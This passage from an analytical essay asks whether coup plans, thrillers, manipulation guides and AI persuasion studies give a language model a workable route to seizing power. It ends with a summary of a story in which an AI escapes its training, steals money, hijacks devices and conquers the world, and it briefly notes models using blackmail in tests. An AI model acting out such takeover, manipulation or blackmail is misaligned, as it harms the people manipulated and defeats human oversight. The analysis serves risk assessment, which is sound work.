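The plotters acted on the night of August 15, after an officer had given the plan away. Mossadeq's chief of staff later said he had known all the details by five that afternoon, but he didn't leave home until eight. Wilber blames the leak mainly on the long delay, much of which the Shah caused. He thinks the coup could still have succeeded if the participants had been more competent. Troops loyal to Mossadeq arrested Colonel Nasiri, the commander of the Imperial Guard, who was carrying the decree that dismissed Mossadeq. Zahedi's choice for chief of staff approached army headquarters, saw tanks, and ran. The CIA's officers sat up all night in the embassy, waiting for a radio-equipped jeep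 that never came. Before six in the morning, Radio Tehran announced that a coup had failed, and later that day the Americans learned that the Shah had fled the country.

### What they improvised

Carroll and two of the colonels had spent two nights on a scheme in which junior commanders would act on their own if the government arrested the leaders. But the scheme needed one colonel to reach those commanders, and the government listed him among the people it had arrested.

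Roosevelt now decided to publicize the decrees. If enough people saw them, Zahedi would look like the lawful prime minister and Mossadeq like the man who had staged a coup. The station got the story to the Associated Press, arranged for American reporters to see Zahedi's decree, and spread copies through the army, which may have given hesitant officers reason to expect that others would side with the Shah. It also hid Zahedi and several others in Americans' houses. Two of its best Iranian agents, who had lost touch with the station, made up an interview with Zahedi and got it printed. To frighten the public, they also sent gangs posing as Tudeh members to smash shops. On the night of August 17, after a four-hour meeting in the embassy compound, the Americans and their Iranian allies agreed to act on August 19 and sent messengers to ask garrisons outside Tehran for help.

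Washington and London had given up. On August 18, headquarters sent Roosevelt a message to stop unless he or the ambassador strongly objected.

The next morning, crowds supporting the Shah began to gather in the bazaar before nine. Agents rushed to lead them. Some soldiers joined in, and others would fire only over the crowd's heads. Royalists captured Radio Tehran soon after two, and Zahedi went on the air that afternoon. A division the plotters had summoned from Kermanshah, 400 miles away, arrived after Tehran had fallen. The Roosevelt Institute for American Studies puts the day's deaths at about 300. Wilber gives no total but says early reports were much too high.

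### Whose coup was it?

Wilber himself writes that nobody will ever know how much the CIA's agents did to cause the events of August 19. Historians have argued about it ever since.

When the planning papers leaked, Gasiorowski concluded in comments that Byrne published that the CIA had stage-managed the whole coup. He thought the papers refuted the claim, common among exiled monarchists, that the coup had been a popular uprising. Brew argues in *The Collapse Narrative* (2019) that Iranian factions played a part, but that the coup would have been impossible without the two intelligence services.

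Darioush Bayandor, a former Iranian diplomat, argues that the CIA's operation failed halfway and Iranian officers who opposed Mossadeq took over, according to a summary of his book in The Washington Times (2010). Gasiorowski replied in *The Causes of Iran's 1953 Coup* (2012) that Bayandor has no major new evidence for giving the main role to Shi'a clerics and disregards a great deal of evidence against it. A writer for Jadaliyya suspects that Bayandor and another author, Takeyh, exaggerate the clergy's role because they detest the Islamic Republic, which clerics now run.

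The clergy's role is especially hard to determine. MERIP's *The CIA Looks Back at the 1953 Coup in Iran* (2000) reports a former CIA officer's view that two ayatollahs had "made the coup a reality" without American help. It also cites an eyewitness who said that so much American money went to the crowds that the dollar fell from 128 rials to under 80. Wilber was already using a rate of 90 in May, though, so the drop may have been smaller than the eyewitness said.

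Gasiorowski makes the stronger case, that the CIA was necessary, because the decrees, the copies of them and Zahedi's hiding place all came at least partly from its work. But neither side gives much credit to the written plan. One side holds that Iranians rescued a failed operation, and the other that the CIA and its agents rescued it by doing things that were not in the plan written in Nicosia. Wilber makes the strongest argument for the plan, which is that everything Roosevelt did after August 16 relied on its original estimate that the army would choose the Shah over Mossadeq. That estimate was right, and it was probably more useful than the timetable.

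### What the planners could take for granted

Wilber and Darbyshire wrote the plan for colleagues, so they could briefly mention or omit things that almost no other reader would have.

- **Networks.** The CIA's station chief had spent five years building up agents in Iran. SIS had Rashidian and his brothers, who had contacts in the army, parliament, the clergy, the press and street gangs, as well as an agent who ran the Shah's household.
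- **Money.** In April, the CIA's director approved $1 million for the Tehran station to use against Mossadeq. In May, the station received separate permission to spend a million rials a week, about $11,000, on members of parliament. It lent one newspaper owner $45,000.
- **A monarch.** Officers would obey the Shah's signature, and he was willing to receive the agencies' envoys.
- **Officers with troops.** The planners assumed that they could find these, and Carroll only just did.
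- **Somewhere to hide.** After the first attempt failed, Zahedi and the others could stay with Americans, and the station could make them identity papers and curfew passes.

### What the CIA learned

Wilber ended his history with a chapter on lessons, some of which he meant as recommendations for similar operations in future. According to the attached report on military planning, the CIA had never put much effort into learning about individual Iranian officers, and its planners discovered that such knowledge was "extremely important, indeed vital". They also regretted not spending more time on the military plan with Zahedi, who took charge of it in the last days without knowing any of the young officers involved.

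Koch also faults the operation's planners for never consulting the CIA's own analysts, in an appendix that the agency released with the rest of his history (CIA 2017). The analysts were telling the president's staff that Mossadeq had survived many plots and would probably survive again, and they learned about the operation only the day before it began. Siegel (2018) notes that senior officials encouraged this separation. Koch suggests that analysts might have made the planners examine their assumptions and prepare for the army's reaction, instead of depending on Roosevelt to improvise. He admits that this is uncertain, and there is a good case that leaving the analysts out did no harm. Carroll did have a contingency plan, but it failed because it depended on a man who was himself likely to be arrested, and an analyst in Washington might not have noticed that either.

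All of this relies heavily on Wilber, who was not a neutral witness. He had helped to write the plan and had run the propaganda, so he is judging his own work when he reports that the propaganda was effective. He was not in Iran during the coup. In the summary of his history, he claims that Mossadeq's desire for personal power was the main force behind his government, and the main text calls Iranians long-winded and illogical, although Iranian agents acting alone did some of the most useful work. He was also proud of the operation. According to *A “Major Victory” for the CIA*, published by The Mossadegh Project, a website sympathetic to Mossadeq, Wilber went to great lengths to get permission to print a letter from the CIA's director about the operation at the front of his memoirs.

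Gasiorowski considered Wilber a competent historian with no obvious reason to distort events, but he wrote that before the full text was available. The text has at least one apparent error. Wilber dates the station's last meeting with the military plotters to August 13, but according to the attached report, Carroll met them on August 15. Researchers can't check much of the account against the original cables, because CIA staff destroyed most of them in 1962. *The Battle for Iran* (Corrigan, 2019), another of the agency's internal histories, lists Wilber's draft among its sources.

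### The plan under the four tests

The Nicosia summary gives the number of votes needed in parliament but contains almost nothing about which troops would do what, because the planners didn't know. The histories are more detailed. Wilber's account, written after the event, describes the officers, the delays and the mistakes at length. So a later description of a plan can contain more of what a plotter would want to know than the plan itself. Neither supplies the judgement of people who had worked in Iran for years. John Waller, who ran the CIA's Iran branch, said officers like him seldom consulted analysts because there was no point in talking to "a man who's only read the books you've read".

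Hardly anyone except the two intelligence services behind the plan had the means to carry it out, and even they had to find most of the officers they needed after their governments had approved it. A model could reproduce all eight pages word for word, but the person who asked for them would still need a ruler like the Shah to work through.

The plan fit the situation in Iran very well in June 1953, but part of it was out of date by the middle of August. A plan this specific becomes outdated much faster than Luttwak's general advice. The part that might apply in another country is the idea of making a coup look legal, which a reader could get from any good history of the period.

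The plan came closest to failing completely on the test of response. On the first night, Mossadegh's side acted on a leak, the coup's leaders were arrested or fled, and the fallback plan failed. The coup succeeded three days later because Roosevelt stayed, the agents improvised, and enough soldiers preferred the Shah.

The Nicosia plan could therefore be carried out, but only barely, and only by the people it was written for. It shows that human writing contains at least one workable plan for seizing power, not just accounts of how seizures turned out. It is much weaker evidence that someone else could take such a plan from an archive and use it.

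## A thriller and two plots against Equatorial Guinea

The British novelist Frederick Forsyth wrote his thriller *The Dogs of War* (1974) for the general public, unlike the Nicosia plan, which Wilber and Darbyshire wrote for a few colleagues. The novel still has a reputation as a working guide to overthrowing a government. R.W. Johnson, reviewing a history of one such attempt for the London Review of Books in 2006, wrote that the novel served for years as a do-it-yourself manual for mercenaries. Ken Connor, who wrote a coup manual himself, praised it as a textbook. Forsyth is therefore the best-known candidate for an exception to Cohen and Hutter's claim that authors can plan conquests only in stories.

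In the novel, a British mining magnate learns that a mountain in the African republic of Zangaro is full of platinum. He hires a mercenary, Cat Shannon, to overthrow the president and install a man who will sign away the mining rights for very little. Shannon visits the country as a tourist, reports that a small force could take it, and spends about three months buying weapons and a ship around Europe. His men land by boat, storm the palace and kill the president. Shannon then cheats his employer by handing the country to allies of an exiled general Shannon once served.

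### The plot that came before the book

Zangaro is a fictional name for Equatorial Guinea, a small former Spanish colony. In the early 1970s its ruler was Francisco Macías Nguema, whose government killed or drove out about a third of the population. Most of what we know about the plot against him comes from *The Wonga Coup* (2006), a history by the Economist journalist Adam Roberts. As the blogger Ethan Zuckerman retells it, a group led by a Scotsman named Alexander Gay loaded a boat called the *Albatross* with weapons, rubber rafts and uniforms. The boat got as far as the Canary Islands, where the Spanish government, working with British intelligence, arrested several of the mercenaries in January 1973.

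In April 1978, the Sunday Times reported that Forsyth had paid for all this. According to The Independent's *Mercenaries aimed to topple oil-rich despot*, the newspaper had obtained the diary of Alan Murphy, a mercenary who took part, and it placed Forsyth at meetings in Hamburg where the plotters got their guns. The Press summarised the story in *‘Day of Jackal’ author ‘paid for bid to seize island’* (1978). Forsyth had supposedly spent £100,000 to win a new homeland for the people of Biafra, a region that had tried to break away from Nigeria and lost the war that followed. He had reported on that war and sided with Biafra. In that summary, the Spanish stopped the expedition at Fuengirola, on the mainland, before it sailed, so even the basic facts were unsettled.

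Forsyth denied the story at the time, but in 2006 he told Roberts that he had discussed the plot with Gay and passed money to the plotters, though only for research. In an interview published in Dawn as *Novelist linked to real-life plot* (2006), he said he had posed as a buyer of black-market arms to get into the mercenaries' meetings. Somebody there raised the idea of overthrowing Equatorial Guinea's government, and he wondered whether he had been "too loose-lipped" and given them the idea himself. Duns, in *The Real Dogs of War*, adds that Forsyth's cover failed when an arms dealer saw his photograph in a Hamburg bookshop's window display for his previous thriller. Two years after the Dawn interview, Forsyth told another reporter that he had promised never to talk about the matter.

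Forsyth was probably more than an observer, since he gave the plotters money, which novelists don't usually do for research. It's less clear that he was the main backer, because the evidence comes largely from mercenaries and from Forsyth, whose account kept changing.

Either way, the plot came first and influenced the book. The arrests came before publication, and the novel has the same target, the same approach by sea and an exiled general who closely resembles Biafra's leader. Duns traces several of the characters to mercenaries Forsyth had met in Biafra. Shannon budgets his operation at £100,000, the sum the Sunday Times said Forsyth had spent. Forsyth may have taken the figure from real accounts, or the newspaper's informants may have read the novel. If Forsyth did suggest the target, he also influenced the plot he later drew on for the book.

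He made one large change to the story, which was that Shannon's boat arrives.

### The plot of 2004

Macías's nephew, Teodoro Obiang, overthrew and killed him in 1979. Obiang belonged to the ruling family and needed no ship or foreign mercenaries, which fits Albrecht and colleagues' finding that insiders do much better. Companies later found oil offshore, and by 2007 the state was taking in $60 million a month (The Foreign Service Journal, 2007).

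Simon Mann, a rich former officer in Britain's special forces, had run mercenary operations in Angola and Sierra Leone. In 2003 he began recruiting men to fly into Malabo, the capital, and replace Obiang with Severo Moto, an opposition leader living in Spain. Mark Thatcher, the son of the former British prime minister, put in money. He later pleaded guilty to charges in South Africa but said he had not knowingly taken part in a coup.

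Mann's group wrote its own plans. The Mail & Guardian's *Memo deepens Thatcher link to coup* (2004) reports that South African authorities seized a long memo Mann wrote before the attempt. An early prospectus, quoted in Salon's *Rent-a-coup*, warned the plotters to expect disloyalty, greed and back-stabbing. Salon's reviewer thinks the warning missed the real danger, boasting. Recruits talked about the plot in Pretoria bars, the leaders talked about it in hotel lobbies, and the head of the advance party invited a documentary maker along.

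But the prospectus also correctly predicted disloyalty, which the planners failed to prevent. According to Johnson, Mann's special assistant, James Kershaw, was passing information to a security consultant, who passed it to South African intelligence.

Mann didn't seem to mind some of the leaks. Johnson writes that Mann hinted at his plans to several governments and took their silence for consent. His group even told South Africa's chief prosecutor. British officials heard of the threat at the end of January 2004 and rewrote their plans for evacuating British nationals (Taipei Times, 2004), but they did not warn Obiang's government. People also discussed the coup at a London seminar beforehand.

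The plotters made their first attempt on February 19. Two old transport planes full of mercenaries took off from South Africa and reached Zambia, but turned back because the aircraft that was supposed to meet them had hit a bird. Mann then obtained a Boeing 727. It was to fly the men from South Africa to Harare, in Zimbabwe, on March 7, pick up weapons from a state arms company, and continue to Malabo. Zimbabwean forces arrested him and about seventy others at the airport. The accused said they were on their way to guard a mine in the Congo, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *The Most Unpleasant Journey of Simon Mann* (2008). Many of the ordinary soldiers may have believed this, because Mann had told them so.

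In Malabo, Obiang's government arrested the advance party, and one of its members died after torture. Mann spent several years in prison in Zimbabwe before a court in Equatorial Guinea sentenced him to another 34. Obiang pardoned him in 2009.

### Did Mann copy the novel?

Journalists have often written that he did. Gulf News' *I really thought I could pull it off* describes the plot as "almost totally lifted" from Forsyth. A description of Roberts's book in the library catalogue of IIE, a South African education group, also presents the novel as the plotters' inspiration, but includes no evidence. Zuckerman, more cautiously, thinks they may well have used it as a guide, but he doesn't name a plotter who did.

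The documented links are weaker. *Simon Mann should have listened to Frederick Forsyth* (Berger, 2008) reports that Forsyth had never spoken to Mann and did not know about the plot in advance. Salon's review, which draws on Roberts, describes mercenaries carrying *The Dogs of War* as a prop and sometimes as a playbook. So people around Mann very probably knew the book, but that doesn't mean they planned from it.

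Both stories have a British ex-officer, outside investors, a replacement president and mineral wealth, but oil and a hated ruler are enough to explain the choice of target. One of the mercenary leaders said that the place had to have oil, and asked who would bother with a coup in Zimbabwe. Mann also departed from the novel where it is most specific. Shannon goes by sea, loads his weapons before sailing for the target, and tells each helper as little as possible. Mann flew, tried to collect his weapons on the way, and told dozens of people. A man working from the book would presumably have copied its methods as well as its setting.

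Mann wrote a memoir, *Cry Havoc* (2011), which Bernard Porter reviewed for the London Review of Books. In it he recalls the war comics and adventure stories that his nanny gave him as a boy, and says she never mentioned that they were "not training manuals for life". He was not talking about Forsyth. The remark suggests that fiction gave him a taste for this sort of adventure, which is different from giving him a plan.

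Sengupta's *An African adventure* blames the failure partly on plotters who confused reality with thrillers and thought success was inevitable. That may be true of some of them, but Mann had a better reason for confidence. Porter describes how, whenever Mann felt that a disaster was coming, he remembered earlier operations that had felt just as bad and had worked. He had too few of these successes to conclude much from them.

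The stronger claim that somebody used the novel concerns the Comoros, a group of islands off East Africa. Forsyth told Berger that when the French mercenary Bob Denard captured the islands, his men had the French edition in their pockets and followed it almost page by page. If so, this is a rare case of plotters who had a manual and succeeded. But Forsyth said only that he believed this, and he had an obvious interest in the story, as Luttwak did in the one about the copy on Oufkir's desk. Denard had also been fighting in Africa since the 1960s, including on the Biafran side, and Forsyth had learned how mercenaries work from men like him, so the novel can't have taught Denard very much.

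### Would the novel's plan have worked?

Berger argues that Mann would have done better to follow the book. In it, Shannon writes a memo to his employer rejecting a landing by air, because officials at the departure airport would notice a charter plane full of men and arms and might arrest everyone. Something similar happened at Harare thirty years later. Johnson, who doesn't mention the memo, also calls it a huge mistake to bring the men and weapons together at Harare. Forsyth thought events had proved him right about small islands, and added that Mann had paid little attention to security.

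The novelist's advice to land by sea was better than the soldier's choice, but the people who planned a sea landing in 1973 also failed. Forsyth said that an informant gave them away. If his novel closely follows their preparations, then someone had already tried its plan against the same country and failed before he published it. Denard's landing shows that going by boat can work, but one success and one failure are weak evidence for the method.

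A boat would not have kept Kershaw quiet, either. South African intelligence knew about Mann's plot, and a voyage would have given it more time to act than a flight did. One of Berger's sources, who knew the plot well, said that Mann had first meant to get his weapons from Uganda and turned to Zimbabwe in desperation when that fell through. So the bad decision at Harare was partly a result of this earlier setback, and a reader who says Mann should have had his weapons ready from the start ignores the trouble he had getting them.

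Porter says the novel's operation goes "like clockwork" and contrasts it with the real one, which had five changes of plan, quarrels, breakdowns, poor intelligence and a backer who failed to produce money when Mann needed it. He exaggerates how smoothly things go for Shannon. A rival pays an assassin to kill Shannon, word of the platinum reaches the Soviet Union, and two of his team die in the attack. But Forsyth chose troubles that Shannon could survive, because a thriller needs danger and also needs the operation to reach its climax. An informer who ends everything at a port halfway through would make a poor plot for a novel, though real operations commonly end that way.

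Forsyth's research put real procedure into a work of fiction, so Cohen and Hutter's distinction between story-worlds and the real world is too sharp for a coup in a small state. But the realism also makes the ending more believable than it should be. A reader who finds the arms deals convincing has little reason to suspect that Forsyth turned a failure into a success. Similarly, a language model that learns to write plans partly from such books could pick up sound details about the preparations along with a false impression of how often they lead to victory.

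### The novel under the four tests

*The Dogs of War* is more detailed than some of the non-fiction. Zuckerman estimates that only about thirty of its four hundred pages describe the coup. Most of the rest concern procurement, shell companies and false papers, and a footnote refers readers to an earlier Forsyth novel for more on one technique. Forsyth was still researching his novels this way decades later, when he telephoned the journalist Colin Freeman to ask for an article and some contacts for a novel about cocaine in West Africa. The publisher's page for the earlier book, Penguin's *The Dogs Of War* (2011), quotes a reviewer who praised its "enormous and convincing detail". Most reviewers have never bought weapons in bulk, though, so they could not judge whether the detail was correct.

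The means are money, a ship and a team of experienced men who trust each other. Shannon already has the team, having just fought a war alongside them, and he finds a backer to pay. Mann had money and good contacts, and still had trouble with both funds and loyalty. An ordinary reader lacks Mann's money and contacts. Forsyth told Reuters he reckoned that forty armed men could take a government that was small, fragile and chaotic enough. Mann assembled more than forty, so he did not fail for lack of men.

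The book has aged most unevenly in how well it fits Equatorial Guinea. Berger visited Malabo in 2008 and recognised the harbour, the palace above it and even the surly soldiers at the nearby junction. Whitaker, in *How oil brought the dogs of war back to Malabo*, also thought the town had changed little since Forsyth used it. But the politics had changed a great deal. Oil had given foreign governments and companies a stake in who ruled, and South Africa's new leaders did not want white-led mercenaries from their country overthrowing African governments. Stephen Armstrong, a journalist who recommends Roberts's history in Five Books' *The Wonga Coup*, thinks Mann's scheme was stuck in the past. A plotter could have confirmed the novel's geography on a map of Malabo without learning about these political changes.

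Response is again the weakest point. Shannon's plan works because everything that matters is in one building, including the president, the armoury and the radio station. In 2004 Obiang had apparently left the country weeks before Mann's men were due, so they could have taken the palace and missed him. His South African security adviser had repeatedly warned him about plots to install Moto. After the arrests, Mann named his fellow plotters and wrote Obiang a six-page paper on how to prevent the next coup.

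## Guides to manipulation and experiments on persuasion

Mann needed soldiers, aircraft and a backer before he could try his plan even once. Advice on manipulating people is much easier to try. A reader can use it at work the next morning, and a language model can use it in any conversation. If human writing contains a route to power that a model could follow, it seems more likely to be in guides to manipulation than in coup plans. Researchers can also test this advice on volunteers, while they have no such way to test a plan for a coup.

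### What the guides are made of

Niccolò Machiavelli had recently lost his job as an official of the Florentine republic when he wrote *The Prince*, around 1513. He argues from examples, such as Oliverotto of Fermo, who invited the leading men of his city to a banquet, had his soldiers kill them, and took over. Machiavelli admits that Cesare Borgia had Oliverotto strangled a year later. Borgia, his main model for a new prince, lost nearly everything soon after his father, the Pope, died. Machiavelli's examples therefore include men who later fell, but he blames Borgia's ruin mostly on bad luck, which allows him to go on recommending Borgia's methods.

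Robert Greene's *The 48 Laws of Power* (1998) has sold more than 1.2 million copies in the United States. Greene took his material from three thousand years of writing about courtiers, generals and con artists. He illustrates each law with a "transgression", in which somebody broke it and suffered for it, and an "observance", in which somebody followed it and gained. Stories selected to fit a law can't test it, because a test would also have to count the people who followed the law and lost. Greene also adds a "reversal" that names exceptions, which makes a law harder to refute but adds no evidence for it.

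Greene's first law is never to outshine the master. In his example, as retold on the wiki Insurer Brain, Nicolas Fouquet, finance minister to Louis XIV of France, gave the king a party so splendid that it wounded the king's vanity, and Fouquet spent his last twenty years in prison. But Fouquet was tried for stealing from the treasury, and the king might well have imprisoned him for that even if the party had been modest.

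Some of the laws also conflict. Barnes & Noble's description of the book presents Law 1 as a lesson in prudence and Law 28, "Enter Action with Boldness", as a lesson in confidence. The reader still has the difficult task of judging which one suits the occasion. Kirkus Reviews also complained of contradictions. Jeffrey Pfeffer, who studies power at Stanford University, said that Greene relied on isolated examples rather than solid research.

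Dov Charney, the founder of the clothing company American Apparel, quoted the laws at board meetings, gave copies of the book to his employees and put Greene on the board. The company fired Charney in 2014. Like Greene's anecdotes, this one is weak evidence about whether the laws work.

### A technique that survived testing

The psychologist Robert Cialdini, in *Influence*, sorts the methods of salespeople and fund-raisers under six principles. People return favours, stick to commitments, copy the crowd, say yes to those they like, defer to authority, and want whatever is scarce. He wrote as someone who had fallen easily for sales pitches all his life. Unlike Machiavelli and Greene, he also ran experiments.

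In Cialdini's best-known experiment, from 1975, his assistants stopped students at Arizona State University and asked them to take a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo. According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *The Door in the Face Technique*, 83 percent refused. The assistants first asked other students to volunteer at a detention centre for two hours a week for at least two years. After turning that down, these students agreed to the zoo trip far more often. Cialdini's explanation was that they felt they owed the assistants a concession for settling for a smaller request.

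In 2015, a large group of researchers reproduced no more than a quarter of the social psychology findings they tested. Cialdini's result held up better. Oliver Genschow's team put the same questions to 410 people in Cologne about 45 years later and found almost the same pattern, he reports in *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, written for SPSP, an association of social psychologists.

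Donovan (2012), in *‘Door-in-the-face’ strategy leads to verbal, but not behavioral compliance*, reports on an analysis that pooled 35 years of studies of the technique. It clearly got people to say yes, but its effect on whether they then did what they had promised was small and not statistically significant. The correlation was 0.126, which means the technique accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in what people did. A fund-raiser might accept that, but a plotter whose recruits agree to take part and then stay at home is worse off than if he had never asked them.

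### What moves opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of language models using such techniques. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

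The experimenters gave each model one of eight instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points, the most of any strategy. Two techniques that campaigners admire did worse than the instruction only to be persuasive: deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, and moral reframing, which ties the issue to that person's values. Giving the model personal details about the participant added less than half a point.

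They also tried a form of best-of-n. At each turn the model wrote at least twelve replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.32 points for openly available models but only 0.63 for commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' replies were too alike to offer much choice. These gains are modest even though the second model had learned from conversations with measured results, and a judge of coup plans has no comparable data to learn from.

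AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes a separate study in which chatbots moved Canadians and Poles by about 10 points during their 2025 national elections, so persuasion on this scale doesn't seem limited to British participants or policy questions.

People may be no better at persuasion than machines. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and four groups of people try to persuade strangers by text. The models beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them tried again after practising against the model that had beaten them,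 but they still lost.

The models' advantage came largely from speed. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while a model produced nearly 300 words in under a second. When the experimenters held a model to human length and pace, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Whether the claims were true hardly mattered to readers, who mostly could not tell. In the earlier experiments, the most persuasive set-ups also made the most mistakes, with nearly 30 percent of their claims inaccurate. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of saying so much.

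A Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested manipulation more directly. Its 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India either discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with the model Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards instead. The experimenters gave the model a hidden goal, and in some conversations also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false scarcity and pressure to conform. The last two are dishonest versions of Cialdini's principles.

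In the policy discussions, these orders raised the share of replies containing such a technique from 8.8 to 30.3 percent. They often made no detectable difference to what people believed or did afterwards, though they did help the model change more minds about supplements, for instance. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and disparaging opponents with more. These are only correlations, and a model may well have appealed to guilt because the conversation was already going badly.

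These findings fit badly with the worry about rare text. The models changed opinions mainly by stating many facts, or claims that sounded factual, and they could have learned these from newspapers and encyclopaedias without needing an obscure manual on mind control.

### From opinions to acts

Cialdini told Knowledge@WPCarey (2007), his university's business publication, that people sometimes act for reasons unrelated to their attitudes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, with their own names and email addresses, after a short conversation with a model. Persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. There was no significant correlation between how much a version of the model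 changed opinions and how many signatures it got.

Here the named techniques worked better than information. Presenting facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. Leading people through a series of growing commitments, an application of one of Cialdini's principles, raised it by 20.6 points, and letting the model mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7. So the guides may contain something useful for getting people to act, although the gap between the best and worst strategies is smaller than the effect of having any conversation.

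Persuasion also changed how much money people gave away. In the trial against human experts, canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for years competed with a model to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus. The model increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

A shift of ten points is an average on a scale of agreement, not a measure of power or a sign that a tenth of the population has changed sides. Still, 48 percent of those who began as opponents ended up on the model's side, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various human persuaders. But most of the effect wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same people again, typically ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after four and a half months.

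A shift of a few points could decide a close election. Winning votes by argument isn't a power grab, since the voters consent, though their consent counts for less if the campaign lied to them. A seizure of power depends more on a small number of people taking a serious risk, and Singh's interviews suggest that their opinions may matter little. Signing a petition or giving 21 pence to charity carries no such risk. The petition trials also found that the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with the cause. If the same is true of plots, a persuasive model would be better at getting disaffected people to act than at changing the minds of loyal ones, but no experiment has come close to testing this.

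### Ten people and a plot

Suppose a plot needs ten particular people, and each independently has a 50% chance of agreeing. The chance that all ten agree is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. If a skilled persuader raises each person's chance to 60%, the chance that all ten agree rises to about six in a thousand, so the plot still fails more than 99 times in 100. The persuader would have to raise each person's chance to about 93% to give the plot an even chance.

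People in a plot influence one another's decisions. If each waits to see what the others will do, as officers do in a coup, the ten may decide almost as a group. In the extreme case, all ten agree or all refuse, and the same persuader raises the plot's chance from 50 to 60 percent.

A good reply to this arithmetic is that a model can approach many more people than a human can. If any ten recruits will do, it can keep asking until ten agree, and refusals matter only if someone who refuses goes to the authorities. Machiavelli thought informers were the reason so few conspiracies succeed. A plotter has to recruit among the discontented, and a discontented man who learns the secret can profit by reporting it.

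Let *p* be the chance that a person agrees and *r* the chance that someone who refuses informs. People who refuse without informing don't affect the result, so we can ignore them. Each remaining answer is a yes with probability *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*), and the chance of ten yeses before the first informer is that probability to the tenth power.

| | Each agrees with chance 0.5 | Each agrees with chance 0.6 |
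|---|---|---|
| Ten particular people must all agree | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Any ten will do, one refuser in ten informs | 39% | 52% |
| Any ten will do, half of refusers inform | 1.7% | 5.6% |

Being able to ask many people is worth far more than being persuasive if few people inform, but most of that benefit disappears if many do. Even these figures overstate the plotter's chances, because they assume that nobody who agrees will talk later, and Mann's own assistant did. They also assume that the model asks one person at a time. If it messaged a hundred people at once, each with an even chance of agreeing, and one refuser in ten informed, it would almost certainly get its ten recruits, but the chance that nobody reported it would be about 0.6 percent. The plot would have to succeed before the reports reached anyone who could stop it.

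The reply also works only if recruits are interchangeable. In a club or a union they often are, because every member's vote counts the same. Carroll's forty officers in Tehran, however, were useful because they had troops, and writing to a million other Iranians would not have produced another officer with troops.

Getting people's attention is harder than sending them messages. Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part for pay, and in the trials against human experts the typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted in 2025 that many people would choose to sit through such conversations.

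### The guides under the four tests

Cialdini gives enough detail for a reader to make a single request. Genschow's team could take his questions from an old paper and use them on strangers in another country. He doesn't supply the rest of the plan, such as whom to approach, what to ask them for, and in what order. Greene writes about larger ambitions, but his advice is so general that a reader could use it afterwards to justify almost any move.

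Following these guides takes far fewer resources than following a coup handbook. Anyone who can hold a conversation can start, and a model can hold thousands at once. Some models have also used blackmail in tests, which requires a secret rather than an argument. But persuasion only gives a plotter the use of what other people have, so someone with troops or votes must still be willing to listen. The companies that build the models are in a stronger position than their users, and they wouldn't need a guide to manipulation to exploit it. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, these companies can decide which positions a model will argue for, and if both sides in a contest rely on the same models, the supplier could tilt the result.

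How well a technique works depends on the people and the subject. Akbulut and colleagues found that Indian participants responded differently from British and American ones in almost every comparison, and that the model did much better with investments than with supplements. Unlike a book, a model can adapt as it goes, and the success of the mixed strategy in the petition trials suggests that this helps a little.

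The experiments reveal least about how people would respond to real attempts to persuade them. Each participant talked to one persuader, heard no rival argue back, and risked nothing by agreeing. The Harvard programme warns that Cialdini's technique may work less well once people notice it, and Thomas Feeley, who led the pooled analysis, thinks they usually do notice eventually. Outside a laboratory, someone who gets a strange proposal can take time to think, ask a friend, put the same question to another chatbot, or call the police.

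## Stories in which a machine takes over the world

Luttwak, Wilber and even Forsyth wrote about seizing power in a single country, which people have really done. Nobody has ever taken over the world, so anyone who describes how to do it has to invent at least the ending. In many stories the conqueror is a machine, and these stories are the closest thing in human writing to a plan that an AI system could use for itself.

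### What Branwen works out and what he skips

Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) is one of the most technical of these stories. Branwen, an essayist who follows machine-learning research closely, wanted to "stretch your imagination" about where the field stood that year. He limited himself to methods and trends that researchers already knew, and he published a version with references to their papers.

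In the story, a researcher at an invented company starts a routine training run of a system called HQU and goes out for the evening. Overnight, HQU becomes far more capable than anyone expected. It reads some old text about an evil machine named Clippy, begins to suspect that it is Clippy, and works out that ruling the world would earn it an enormous reward. It copies itself out through a badly written website, steals cryptocurrency, rents computers with the money, and breaks into about a billion devices. It then sets people against each other online, uses hijacked drones to destroy a government AI that has noticed it, and has defeated humanity by the end of the first month.

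Branwen gives specific figures for computing. Clippy spends $50 million an hour, and its attack on the world's devices takes 15 minutes. In its first week it uses roughly 100,000 times as much computing as the original run. Branwen assumes that costs fall by a tenth each time total use doubles, and correctly calculates that sixteen doublings reduce them to about a fifth (0.9^16 is 0.185).

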